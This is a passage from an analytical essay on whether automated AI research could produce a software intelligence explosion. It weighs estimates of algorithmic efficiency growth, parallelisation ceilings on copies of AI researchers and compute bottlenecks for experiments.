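r = log(yearly multiple of efficiency) ÷ log(yearly multiple of effort)

If efficiency and effort both triple, r is exactly 1. Published estimates of efficiency growth run from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
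| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which studied small language models, is the source of the low rate. The middle rate is rounded from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Both cover only pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The high rate, from a 2026 analysis by Ho, also counts improvements made after pretraining. Parker Whitfill and colleagues also include these improvements but estimate a rate of only 3.5-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.1 if effort triples each year.

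Even the middle rate is uncertain. Tadepalli estimates its doubling time at 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. With effort tripling each year, that range alone implies an r between 0.5 and 1.7. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at roughly two- to sixfold a year. Whitfill has also argued that the method fails to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs, and that correcting for this might reduce the total gain since 2012 by about a factor of ten. The remaining gain would be about twofold a year, with an r of 0.6.

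Other measurements of efficiency at a fixed task are close to the middle rate. Tadepalli reports that the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halves every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year. The cost of running freely available language models at a given score on a difficult science test fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. This last figure is especially useful because a feedback loop depends on running costs. It gives an r of 1.1, but the 90% range for the yearly fall in cost is 1.5-fold to nearly sevenfold.

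There is less support for a tenfold yearly reduction in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. The yearly reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and the paper describes the method as "quite unreliable".

Comparing pretraining gains with all research effort underestimates r, because much of that effort goes into other parts of AI. Including the gains from those other parts avoids this problem, but they are harder to measure. An r of about 1 is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the period when computing was growing, with a real possibility that it was closer to 2.

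The calculation will get harder as AI systems do more of the research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that increase has made total effort grow faster than threefold a year, the ratio will be too low until progress catches up.

### Gains that depend on scale

All of these calculations attribute improvements in efficiency to research. Gundlach and colleagues challenge this by showing that much of the measured gain appears only when developers use more computing power.

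Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, a later study changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes, which included a switch from an older design, reduced the computing needed 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Published estimates for methods the study did not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

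Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers introduced it in 2017, and it replaced an earlier design, the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with computing. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing typically used to train a notable model in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more at large scale, contributes another 3.7-fold gain.

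On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that could be reconstructed. That gain is about 2.1-fold a year, which gives an r of 0.7 if effort tripled each year.

An idea that becomes more valuable as computing power grows keeps producing measured progress long after its discovery. Suppose a company trains the same modern design every year, increasing only the computing power. The design's efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Historical growth in efficiency can therefore reflect increased computing power as well as new research.

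Scale-dependent gains would still be possible once computing stops growing, because a company with a large but fixed stock of chips would receive the full benefit of any new idea that works at that scale. If the budgets of 2023 had been available throughout, the transformer would have delivered its 352-fold gain at once in 2017. The other reconstructed gains multiply to only about tenfold (3.7 × 2.6), or at most 1.5-fold a year over the next six years, which gives an r of about 0.35 if effort tripled annually. If the gap between 3,360-fold and 22,000-fold also consists of gains made after 2017, the rate would be about twofold a year and r about 0.6.

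On this account, progress with a fixed amount of computing would consist of rare large jumps separated by slow improvement. An average r would therefore be a poor forecast for any particular year. Researchers with little computing could also miss the next idea as good as the transformer, because it might look unimpressive in the small experiments they can run.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, however. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model, so a small error in how fast the transformer's advantage grows would change the figure considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers but little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length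 before answering. Ho and a co-author estimated that reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computing, though it makes the models more expensive to run.

### Research with fixed computing

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, and use two simple equations to show why this matters. The usual assumption is:

C = A × T

Here C is the capability of an AI system, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computing. Doubling A always doubles C, however much computing is available. Their deliberately extreme alternative is:

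C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Suppose T stays at 100. When A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 under both equations. When A rises to 1,000, capability reaches 100,000 under the first equation but stays at 10,000 under the second, because the company lacks the computing power to benefit from its better algorithms. In that case, automating research would bring a burst of progress followed by a halt, whatever the historical value of r.

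They also suggest an explanation that is less discouraging for a feedback loop. Researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because computing power was growing and companies wanted to use it. They had little reason to look for methods that need far more computing power than anyone has, and they couldn't have tested them. If computing power stopped growing, researchers could look for better ways to use what they had, as some academic laboratories already do.

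Forethought draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Each increase in computing power may have opened up a new set of easy discoveries, which researchers then used up. If computing power stayed fixed, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, and returns could fall more steeply than in the historical data.

The 700-fold gain in the efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's level of performance is some evidence that such a search can succeed. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the gain came from replacing the LSTM. The target also stayed the same, so the training runs needed to reach it became smaller. The gain averaged 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, well above the 1.5-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models. If effort tripled each year, this gives an r of about 0.85. Some of the ideas behind the gain may still have come from researchers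 with access to ever larger computers.

Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated what small-scale research could achieve. They mostly tested methods that became standard in large models, which would tend to exclude tricks that work only in small ones. With computing held fixed, the evidence therefore suggests an r for training efficiency between 0.35 and 0.85. For r to exceed 1 across the whole loop, gains not counted in training efficiency, such as new abilities and better use of finished models, would have to make up the difference. Forethought's upward adjustments are large enough for that, but they are the least certain part of its estimate.

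### Weak data and better experiments

More historical data of the same kind would not resolve this, because nobody knows which research effort to count. For example, transformers rely on residual connections (shortcuts between network layers), which researchers developed for image recognition, so counting only language researchers would leave out the people who invented these connections. Counting only staff at leading AI companies would also miss university researchers, whose ideas those companies use.

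The choice of how to measure research effort matters because the leading companies grow much faster than the field around them. Tadepalli cites growth of only about 23% a year in research and engineering staff across the sector. If efficiency triples each year, using that rate for the growth of effort gives an r of about 5 instead of 1. That is too high because it leaves out the growth in computing, but an r based only on the fastest-growing companies is probably too low.

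The data on progress are also poor. Most estimates give one average rate for a decade, so researchers must assume steady progress, although reasoning models may have accelerated it. Companies have become more secretive, and Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of the computing power used for training since 2024 are uncertain. They ask companies to publish those figures, along with how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI systems for research.

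Even perfect records would come from a period when researchers, computing and data all grew together, whereas an experiment can change one of them at a time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then comparing what they discover. If teams with more researchers but no more computing made much faster progress, that would be good evidence that a self-improvement loop could run without more chips. Such a trial would be expensive, though using AI systems in place of human researchers could reduce the cost. Companies could instead ask their managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. The answers would be much weaker evidence than a trial, but they could be collected within weeks.

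Another experiment could separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Researchers would train the same model on datasets from different years, then train models of different designs on the same dataset. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and the researcher Beren Millidge argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, the prospects for a feedback loop depend on whether AI systems can produce better data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time gain, but that AI systems could help to design the practice environments used in later training.

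Researchers could also search for new methods using only small models and then test the best ones at much larger scales. If the gains carried over reliably, small experiments would be enough to make progress, and a fixed supply of computing power would be less of a limit, but such experiments would be a poor guide to large models if the ranking of methods changed with scale. The final test would require a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which few other organisations can afford.

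## Researchers that can be copied

Nearly all measurements of r are based on research done by humans, who need decades of training, master only a small part of their field and cannot be copied. AI researchers would not have most of these limits, so their returns could be higher than historical returns. But if a company ran millions of copies, most of them might have little to add.

### The burden of knowledge

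Research can get harder because of researchers' own limits as well as the problems they study. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005), Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones, who devised the equation) argued that newcomers have more to learn as discoveries pile up. They can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialise and rely on colleagues for the rest. Using records of individual inventors, he found that over time they trained for longer, specialised more narrowly and worked in larger teams.

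In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones gives aircraft as an example. The Wright brothers were a team of two, but designing and manufacturing the engines of a modern airliner takes people from 30 PhD disciplines. He also cites a 2025 analysis of papers and patents by Hill and colleagues, who found that researchers' work tends to have less impact the further they move from their previous subject. This "pivot penalty" grew between the 1970s and the 1990s, and had grown again by the 2010s. The increase fits the burden of knowledge, although newcomers to a field may also get less attention than they deserve.

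Longer training alone cannot explain much of the decline. Researchers who started work at 35 instead of 25 and retired at 65 would lose a quarter of their working years, but measured research productivity in the US economy fell 41-fold. The burden of knowledge could be a major cause only if narrow expertise and large teams also made each year of work far less productive, which is much harder to measure.

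A company can train an AI system once and then make copies that have all its knowledge. General language models are also trained on a far wider range of text than any person has read. Benjamin Jones thinks this breadth could make them creative, because he sees new ideas largely as combinations of existing ones. But he noted in April 2026 that the most successful discovery tools so far, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, were specialised systems without it.

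If AI carries some of the burden, human teams should shrink, and he expects them to. The evidence so far is mixed. Fourie, in *AI and the Research Team*, reports that AI is associated with larger teams, yet individual mathematicians working with AI now produce research-grade results. Fourie's explanation is that AI first makes projects cheaper, so laboratories take on more of them, and later reduces how many people each one needs. If so, today's larger teams do not show that the burden will persist.

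An AI that condenses existing knowledge for human researchers may also discard something that later proves valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this risk and finds that AI helps when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but can slow innovation in between. The model describes AI assistants better than fully automated research, because a human brain still combines the knowledge.

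Removing the burden of knowledge would lower β, the rate at which past progress slows further progress, and so raise r. If the burden causes a fifth of β in a field with an r of 0.85, removing it would raise r to about 1.06, just above the threshold for acceleration. A fifth is only an illustration, and the true share may be smaller in AI, which is a young field with less to learn than aircraft engineering. The rest of β would remain because others have already made the easy discoveries.

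### How many copies there could be

Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train such a system could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. It expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

Chan and colleagues made a similar estimate for OpenAI, which has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, for a range of 2 million to 200 million.

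This calculation assumes that customers get no computing and that an expert-level system takes about as much computing to run as today's systems. Forethought warns that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until better software made them more efficient.

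An AI research workforce could grow much faster than a human one, whatever its initial size. US research effort has grown by 4.3% a year, so a hundredfold increase would take more than a century, though Chan and colleagues put it at seven decades. Better software has recently cut the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance about 3.2-fold a year, while the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of copies by 100 in about two years. With a fixed stock of chips, it would take about four years, even if AI researchers did not speed up progress.

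Companies can also move computing to AI researchers from other uses, but only until there is none left to move. Cunningham and colleagues cite a hundredfold increase in the share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding. An increase that large is possible only if the share started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%.

### Why copies repeat one another

For human researchers, λ seems to be below 1. A 2020 analysis by Sequeira and Neves, cited by Erdil and colleagues, pooled many earlier estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Copies of one AI system could duplicate each other's work even more than people do, because they share the same weights (the numbers set in training) and so tend to pursue the same ideas.

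Suppose a researcher working on a problem is equally likely to think of any of 1,000 experiments. A thousand copies choosing independently would cover about 632 different experiments, and the other 368 choices would be repeats. Ten thousand copies would cover nearly all 1,000, and a million would add almost nothing. If the copies had favourites, as real researchers do, they would cover fewer. A coordinator could get a thousand copies to cover the whole list by assigning each a different experiment, but this would not add any experiments to the list.

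*AgentRxiv* (2025) tested a small version of this. Three laboratories of AI agents worked in parallel and wrote 40 papers each. They took 42 to 64 hours, compared with 51 hours for a single laboratory, and cost $280 in total instead of $92. The three laboratories reached given levels of accuracy sooner but duplicated some work, so tripling the workforce sped up progress somewhat at a lower return per dollar. Three laboratories are too few to show what would happen with thousands, and AI agents have improved a great deal since early 2025.

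### Trammell's ceiling

The Jones equation accounts for duplicated work but sets no limit on how many researchers can be useful. With a λ of 0.3, a thousandfold larger workforce makes progress eight times as fast, and a millionfold larger one makes it 63 times as fast. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, at which a thousandfold larger workforce would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast, or a year's progress in about half an hour. They acknowledge that such models may not hold for extremely large workforces, because economists have checked them only against growth of a few percent a year.

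Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes a ceiling. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that a company with twice the workers and machines can at least make twice as many cars, but two research teams that invent the same algorithm have achieved no more than one. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and put the results together. He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". In his model:

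useful research effort = min(raw research effort, capacity for parallel work)

Trammell gives the example of a factory where robots make robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, which would raise the limit on how fast they could increase productivity. For AI research, he gives the example of Anthropic's work on agent teams, which let one project make good use of more computing power.

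A company also can't avoid the ceiling by trying everything at once. If each of the 10 trillion adjustable numbers in a large model could only be 0 or 1, there would still be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results. Part of the delay comes from waiting for experiments, and the rest comes from coordination, since a million AI researchers must avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine their improvements. Combining them is difficult because improvements can overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found with small language models.

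### Why an r above 1 is not enough

Forethought's model of an intelligence explosion starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, but twice as many researchers are writing them. The doublings therefore take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Without a ceiling on efficiency, infinitely many would fit into eight months. In this example, r is about 1.7.

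Now suppose that only 16 researchers can work usefully at the same time. The first five doublings happen on schedule. The sixth takes 0.95 months instead of 0.47, because half of the 32 researchers have nothing useful to do, and every doubling after that takes 50% longer than the one before. Ideas still get harder to find at the same rate, and r is still 1.7, but progress slows down.

The ceiling could also rise as technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as usual. If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technological frontier, progress accelerates more gradually. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating. The table applies these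 cases, and a fourth in which the ceiling never rises, to Forethought's example once the ceiling has been reached.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold or more | 75% | Acceleration, as in the original example |
| 1.75-fold | 86% | Slower acceleration |
| 1.5-fold | 100% | Steady exponential growth |
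| None | 150% | Slowdown |

All four rows have the same r. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which would be enough for acceleration in the usual model. In Trammell's model, acceleration also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so we can learn little about the ceiling's rise from past growth rates. An r below 1 is more informative because it rules out acceleration on fixed inputs with or without a ceiling.

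Some ceiling almost certainly exists, but it may be too high to matter for a long time. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people already do some kind of research on AI software. Most of them do not work on the leading systems, and many probably repeat each other's work, but the field has kept progressing as it has grown. Trammell still expects that automating R&D will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to inferring one, and especially its date, from growth rates alone.

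### Advantages over human teams

Trammell suggests that AI researchers could outperform an equally large human workforce, partly because they could be much easier to coordinate. New copies start with identical knowledge, don't need years of training, and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects these advantages could greatly raise the ceiling when machines take over from people. This gain would happen only once, though, and a workforce that kept multiplying could eventually reach the new ceiling too.

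Each copy could also get better at judging which experiments are worth running. This seems the most important advantage because it doesn't require more researchers. If a new model picks a promising experiment twice as often, every copy improves as soon as the company installs it, whereas a human laboratory would have to teach each scientist separately. Better judgement could add more to research effort than the number of copies suggests, since many mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

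AI researchers presumably would not leave to found a competitor. Trammell says some growth models suggest this would greatly speed up technological progress. The effect on AI as a whole is less clear, because people who change jobs also take ideas to companies that lack them.

Developers could make the copies different from one another. Trammell considers today's lack of variety a severe limitation, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than "an Einstein and a Bohr". But a neural network is easier to change than a brain, so further training could eventually make a group of AI researchers more varied than a human team. This variety would help only if the models' unusual ideas were good, and a company that keeps selecting the models with the best test scores may end up with similar ones again.

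### A million copies for a week

If a company ran a thousand copies of one good researcher around the clock at human speed, they would do 168,000 hours of work in a week, which would take one person 84 years at 2,000 hours a year. A million copies would do 84,000 years of work in the same week. It is unclear how much more the company would get from the additional 83,916 years of work.

Running many copies of an AI researcher helps a great deal if the work divides easily. A million copies could check a huge body of code for bugs, build practice environments for training future models, or try to reproduce thousands of published results. A thousand copies might need months or years to do the same work. But such tasks run out, and checking the same code a hundred times is not a hundred times as useful as checking it once.

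Extra copies help less when each step depends on the last. A project that needs seven rounds of experiments, each lasting a day, takes seven days however many researchers work on it. Extra copies only allow more ideas to be considered in each round. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand independent ideas is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. A thousand times as many researchers would therefore find a best idea only about 50% further above average, even if they had enough computing to test every idea and could recognise the best one.

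A bell curve may understate the benefit, because a few ideas, such as the transformer, are worth far more than the rest. If one idea in a million is that good, a thousand independent attempts have a 0.1% chance of finding it and a million have a 63% chance. This is the best argument for the larger group, but copies of one researcher do not make independent attempts. If that researcher would never think of the idea, a million copies won't either. The company might do better to run fewer copies of several different researchers and let each think for longer.

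Trammell suggests measuring where extra researchers stop helping by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and a fixed time to work on it. The results would show at what group size new agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. The experiment would be a good start, but using a single target may make research look easier to divide than it is. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that agents are good at improving one measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together.

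Drug companies have already found that adding staff and money can bring little extra output, partly because so many of them pursue the same targets. Prices and regulation also held back output, so their experience is not a clean test of Trammell's ceiling. Some of the crowding was useful, since zasocitinib improved on an earlier drug with the same target.

Much of the duplication in drug research comes from rivalry, because each company wants its own product and has little reason to tell the others what failed. Competing AI companies would have the same problem, and it might be worse if their models learned from similar data and favour similar ideas. Copies within one company could avoid duplication more easily. If 50 of them began work on the same idea, they could compare notes within minutes, and 49 could move on to something else.

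## Computing for experiments and the comparison with clinical trials

A million copies of an AI researcher could think of many experiments, but a company still needs chips to run them. Similarly, drug companies can now produce candidate drugs cheaply but still have to test them in people. If computing limits AI research the way trials limit drug research, adding AI researchers would soon stop helping, even if r was above 1 in the past.

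### What research computing pays for

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. About 10% of it went to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, artificial training data and other research. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes forecasts for the end of the year.

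Final runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two smaller Chinese companies, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Experiments probably account for a smaller share of actual computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

Heavy spending on experiments does not prove that they are irreplaceable. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes the stronger claim that AI companies are short of computing for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that ten times the computing would make work on the Gemini models perhaps five times as fast. It adds that chips running AI researchers cannot run experiments at the same time, and concludes that a company should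 run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as its employees'. That conclusion goes too far, because even an ordinary researcher can save computing by catching a bug early or stopping an experiment that is clearly failing.

### How an experiment differs from a trial

AI experiments vary enormously in size. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research skill, gave each participant up to 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, to work on a research problem. At the typical price of $2 an hour, that costs at most $80. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 needed 40,000 to 100,000 of these chips for 90 to 165 days. At the midpoints of those ranges and the same hourly price, this would cost roughly $400 million. The table compares both with a drug trial, using Santoro's average costs.

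| | Drug trial in people | Small AI research project | Largest AI training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $4 million to $20 million, often far more | About $80 | About $400 million |
| Duration | Months to years | Days | Three to six months |
| Number at once | Depends on finding enough patients | Tens of thousands on the chips for one large run | One or a few per company |
| Outside permission | Always | Rarely | Rarely |
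| Effect of progress on cost | Often raises it | Lowers it | Lowers it for a given level of performance |

The small project has almost nothing in common with a trial. The largest training runs are more like trials, since they take months and use so many chips that a company can afford few of them. But a company can shorten a training run, within limits, by using more chips. Adding patients to a trial lets doctors detect smaller effects, but it doesn't make the disease progress faster.

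AI companies rarely need outside permission to train a model, but they do need it to build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Computing has still grown very quickly. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to it for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Drug companies can't expand clinical trials as freely, because the number of people with a disease limits how many patients they can enrol.

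Progress in drug development can also make later trials larger. Once a good drug exists, the next candidate may have to beat it, and a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect half the difference. By contrast, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for AI experiments, as the 700-fold fall in the computing needed to match GPT-2 shows. However, companies have mostly used such gains to build more capable models, and have also made their training runs larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year in training computing, against 3.3-fold for the world's stock of AI chips. At those rates, the number of the largest training runs that the world's chips could perform falls by about 18 to 34% a year.

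### The thirtyfold ceiling

Economists use a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output, to describe how far one input can replace another. The usual one for this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is computing for experiments, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today. The weight α (alpha) sets how much computing matters, and ρ (rho) sets how easily labour can replace it. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2 and computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use 2% more computing per researcher. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarcer input limits the pace of software progress.

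Tom Davidson uses this formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His main example sets α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. If labour grows a thousandfold while computing stays at 1, L^ρ is 1,000^(−0.2), or about 0.25. The average of 1 and 0.25 is about 0.63, and raising that to the power of −5 gives a pace roughly ten times today's. A millionfold increase in labour gives 24 times today's pace. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), so adding AI researchers can speed up progress by a factor of at most 32.

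The ceiling depends very strongly on ρ:

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | None |

Moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling from 32 to more than a thousand, but it less than doubles the pace with a thousand times the labour. A ceiling can therefore matter a lot in the long run and much less in the early stages of automation. The ceiling also limits only the pace of progress, which will eventually slow again if discoveries keep getting harder while computing stays fixed.

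Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ elsewhere in the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that acceleration from software alone would end before software became ten times as efficient. If ρ is −0.4, progress could never be more than about six times as fast as it is now.

Davidson treats α as less important, but it also strongly affects the ceiling. If companies minimise their costs, α is computing's share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that share at about two-thirds for leading AI companies. With α at two-thirds and ρ still at −0.2, the ceiling drops from 32 to about 8.

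A large computing share weakens the feedback loop even without a ceiling. If σ is exactly 1, research effort equals K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), so doubling the labour raises effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts r to a third of its measured value, which puts all their estimates for AI below 1. The DeepMind researcher's guess fits their two-thirds share for computing quite well, since with that share ten times the computing would make progress 4.6 times as fast (10^(2/3)).

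### Evidence from four AI companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and how much more of it companies used per employee in response indicates how well one can replace the other. If the relative price of computing halves, a sixfold increase in computing per employee implies a σ of about 2.6, while a 1.4-fold increase implies a σ of 0.5.

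Their baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate, extra researchers could make up for a fixed supply of computing, and a software intelligence explosion would again require only an r above 1.

The other model assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models. The important quantity is then the number of such experiments a company can afford, and their price has risen because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

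The data on research computing are very weak. Whitfill and Wu started from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, then applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's breakdown implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs. Because the method depends only on changes, using the wrong ratio would matter only if the true ratio varied, and nobody knows whether it did.

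This assumption does the most damage to the model with large experiments. If research computing is always a third of training computing, each company can, by construction, run the same number of large experiments every year. The estimate of σ then depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices, after allowing for the size of the training runs, and not on whether companies actually ran more or fewer large experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that the assumption "could be badly wrong".

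The baseline result is also less certain than its standard error suggests. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. With data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, and a different way of calculating computing prices lowers it to 0.89. A σ of 0.89 is below the threshold, but with an α of 0.5 it implies a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace, which would hardly matter at first.

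Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. That is fair, because the answer depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful, and the data are not enough to determine that.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson argues that estimates of how easily labour can replace capital in the wider economy probably make computing look like a tighter limit than it is. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation. They also tend to be lower over short periods than over long ones, because companies need time to reorganise around whatever input has become abundant. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise within days or weeks, but this may be optimistic, since they would need experiments to find out which new ways of working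 succeed.

He also objects that these estimates describe adding more workers, not better ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. But better researchers get past the ceiling only if they learn more from the same computing. Learning twice as much from each experiment has the same effect as doubling K, so it doubles the ceiling.

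*TasteVal* tests whether AI systems can do this. Jaffe and Sherburn had AI models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight research problems, and the same AI coding agent carried out everyone's instructions. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). If that advantage carried over to leading AI companies, it would raise a ceiling of 32 to about 74. The best models' computing efficiency has also doubled about every three months since December 2025.

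The tasks were deliberately easy to check and gave quick feedback, so they favour AI more than most research does. The final scores also improved much more slowly than computing efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts' scores. *MLS-Bench* (2026) found poorer judgement in somewhat older models. In its usual tests of language-model training, agents could train a small model at full size three times. Four of the five agents did worse when they could instead divide the computing for two of those runs among experiments of any size.

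Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments rather than computing itself, and better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If doubling efficiency doubles both the AI labour and the number of useful experiments, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is then once again that r exceeds 1, and the ceiling on research effort rises as the technology improves.

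The efficiency gains may carry over only partly to experiments. For example, a company might need a fourfold rise in efficiency to run twice as many useful experiments. In that case, with a σ of 1 and computing at two-thirds of spending, r would have to exceed 1.5 for progress to accelerate. If σ were below 1, experiments alone would eventually limit the rate of progress, and r would have to exceed 2. The central estimate of r for language models is about 1, which would only just reach the threshold even if the gains carried over completely.

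Sceptics can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that a company with fixed computing can't run more of them. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, because progress should have slowed if nothing could replace large experiments. It is weaker evidence that a thousand times the labour would help, since companies also had far more computing for smaller experiments during those years.

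Davidson also finds a low ceiling implausible in itself. After discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour, he thinks progress could become at least ten times as fast, and probably at least thirty. AI systems could also look for routes to better AI that need few large experiments, such as better tools for existing models, and only one such route has to work. These intuitions are reasonable but untested. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could still believe in a low ceiling. He gave a 10 to 40% chance that software alone would, within a year, produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training computing.

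### The slowed-down company

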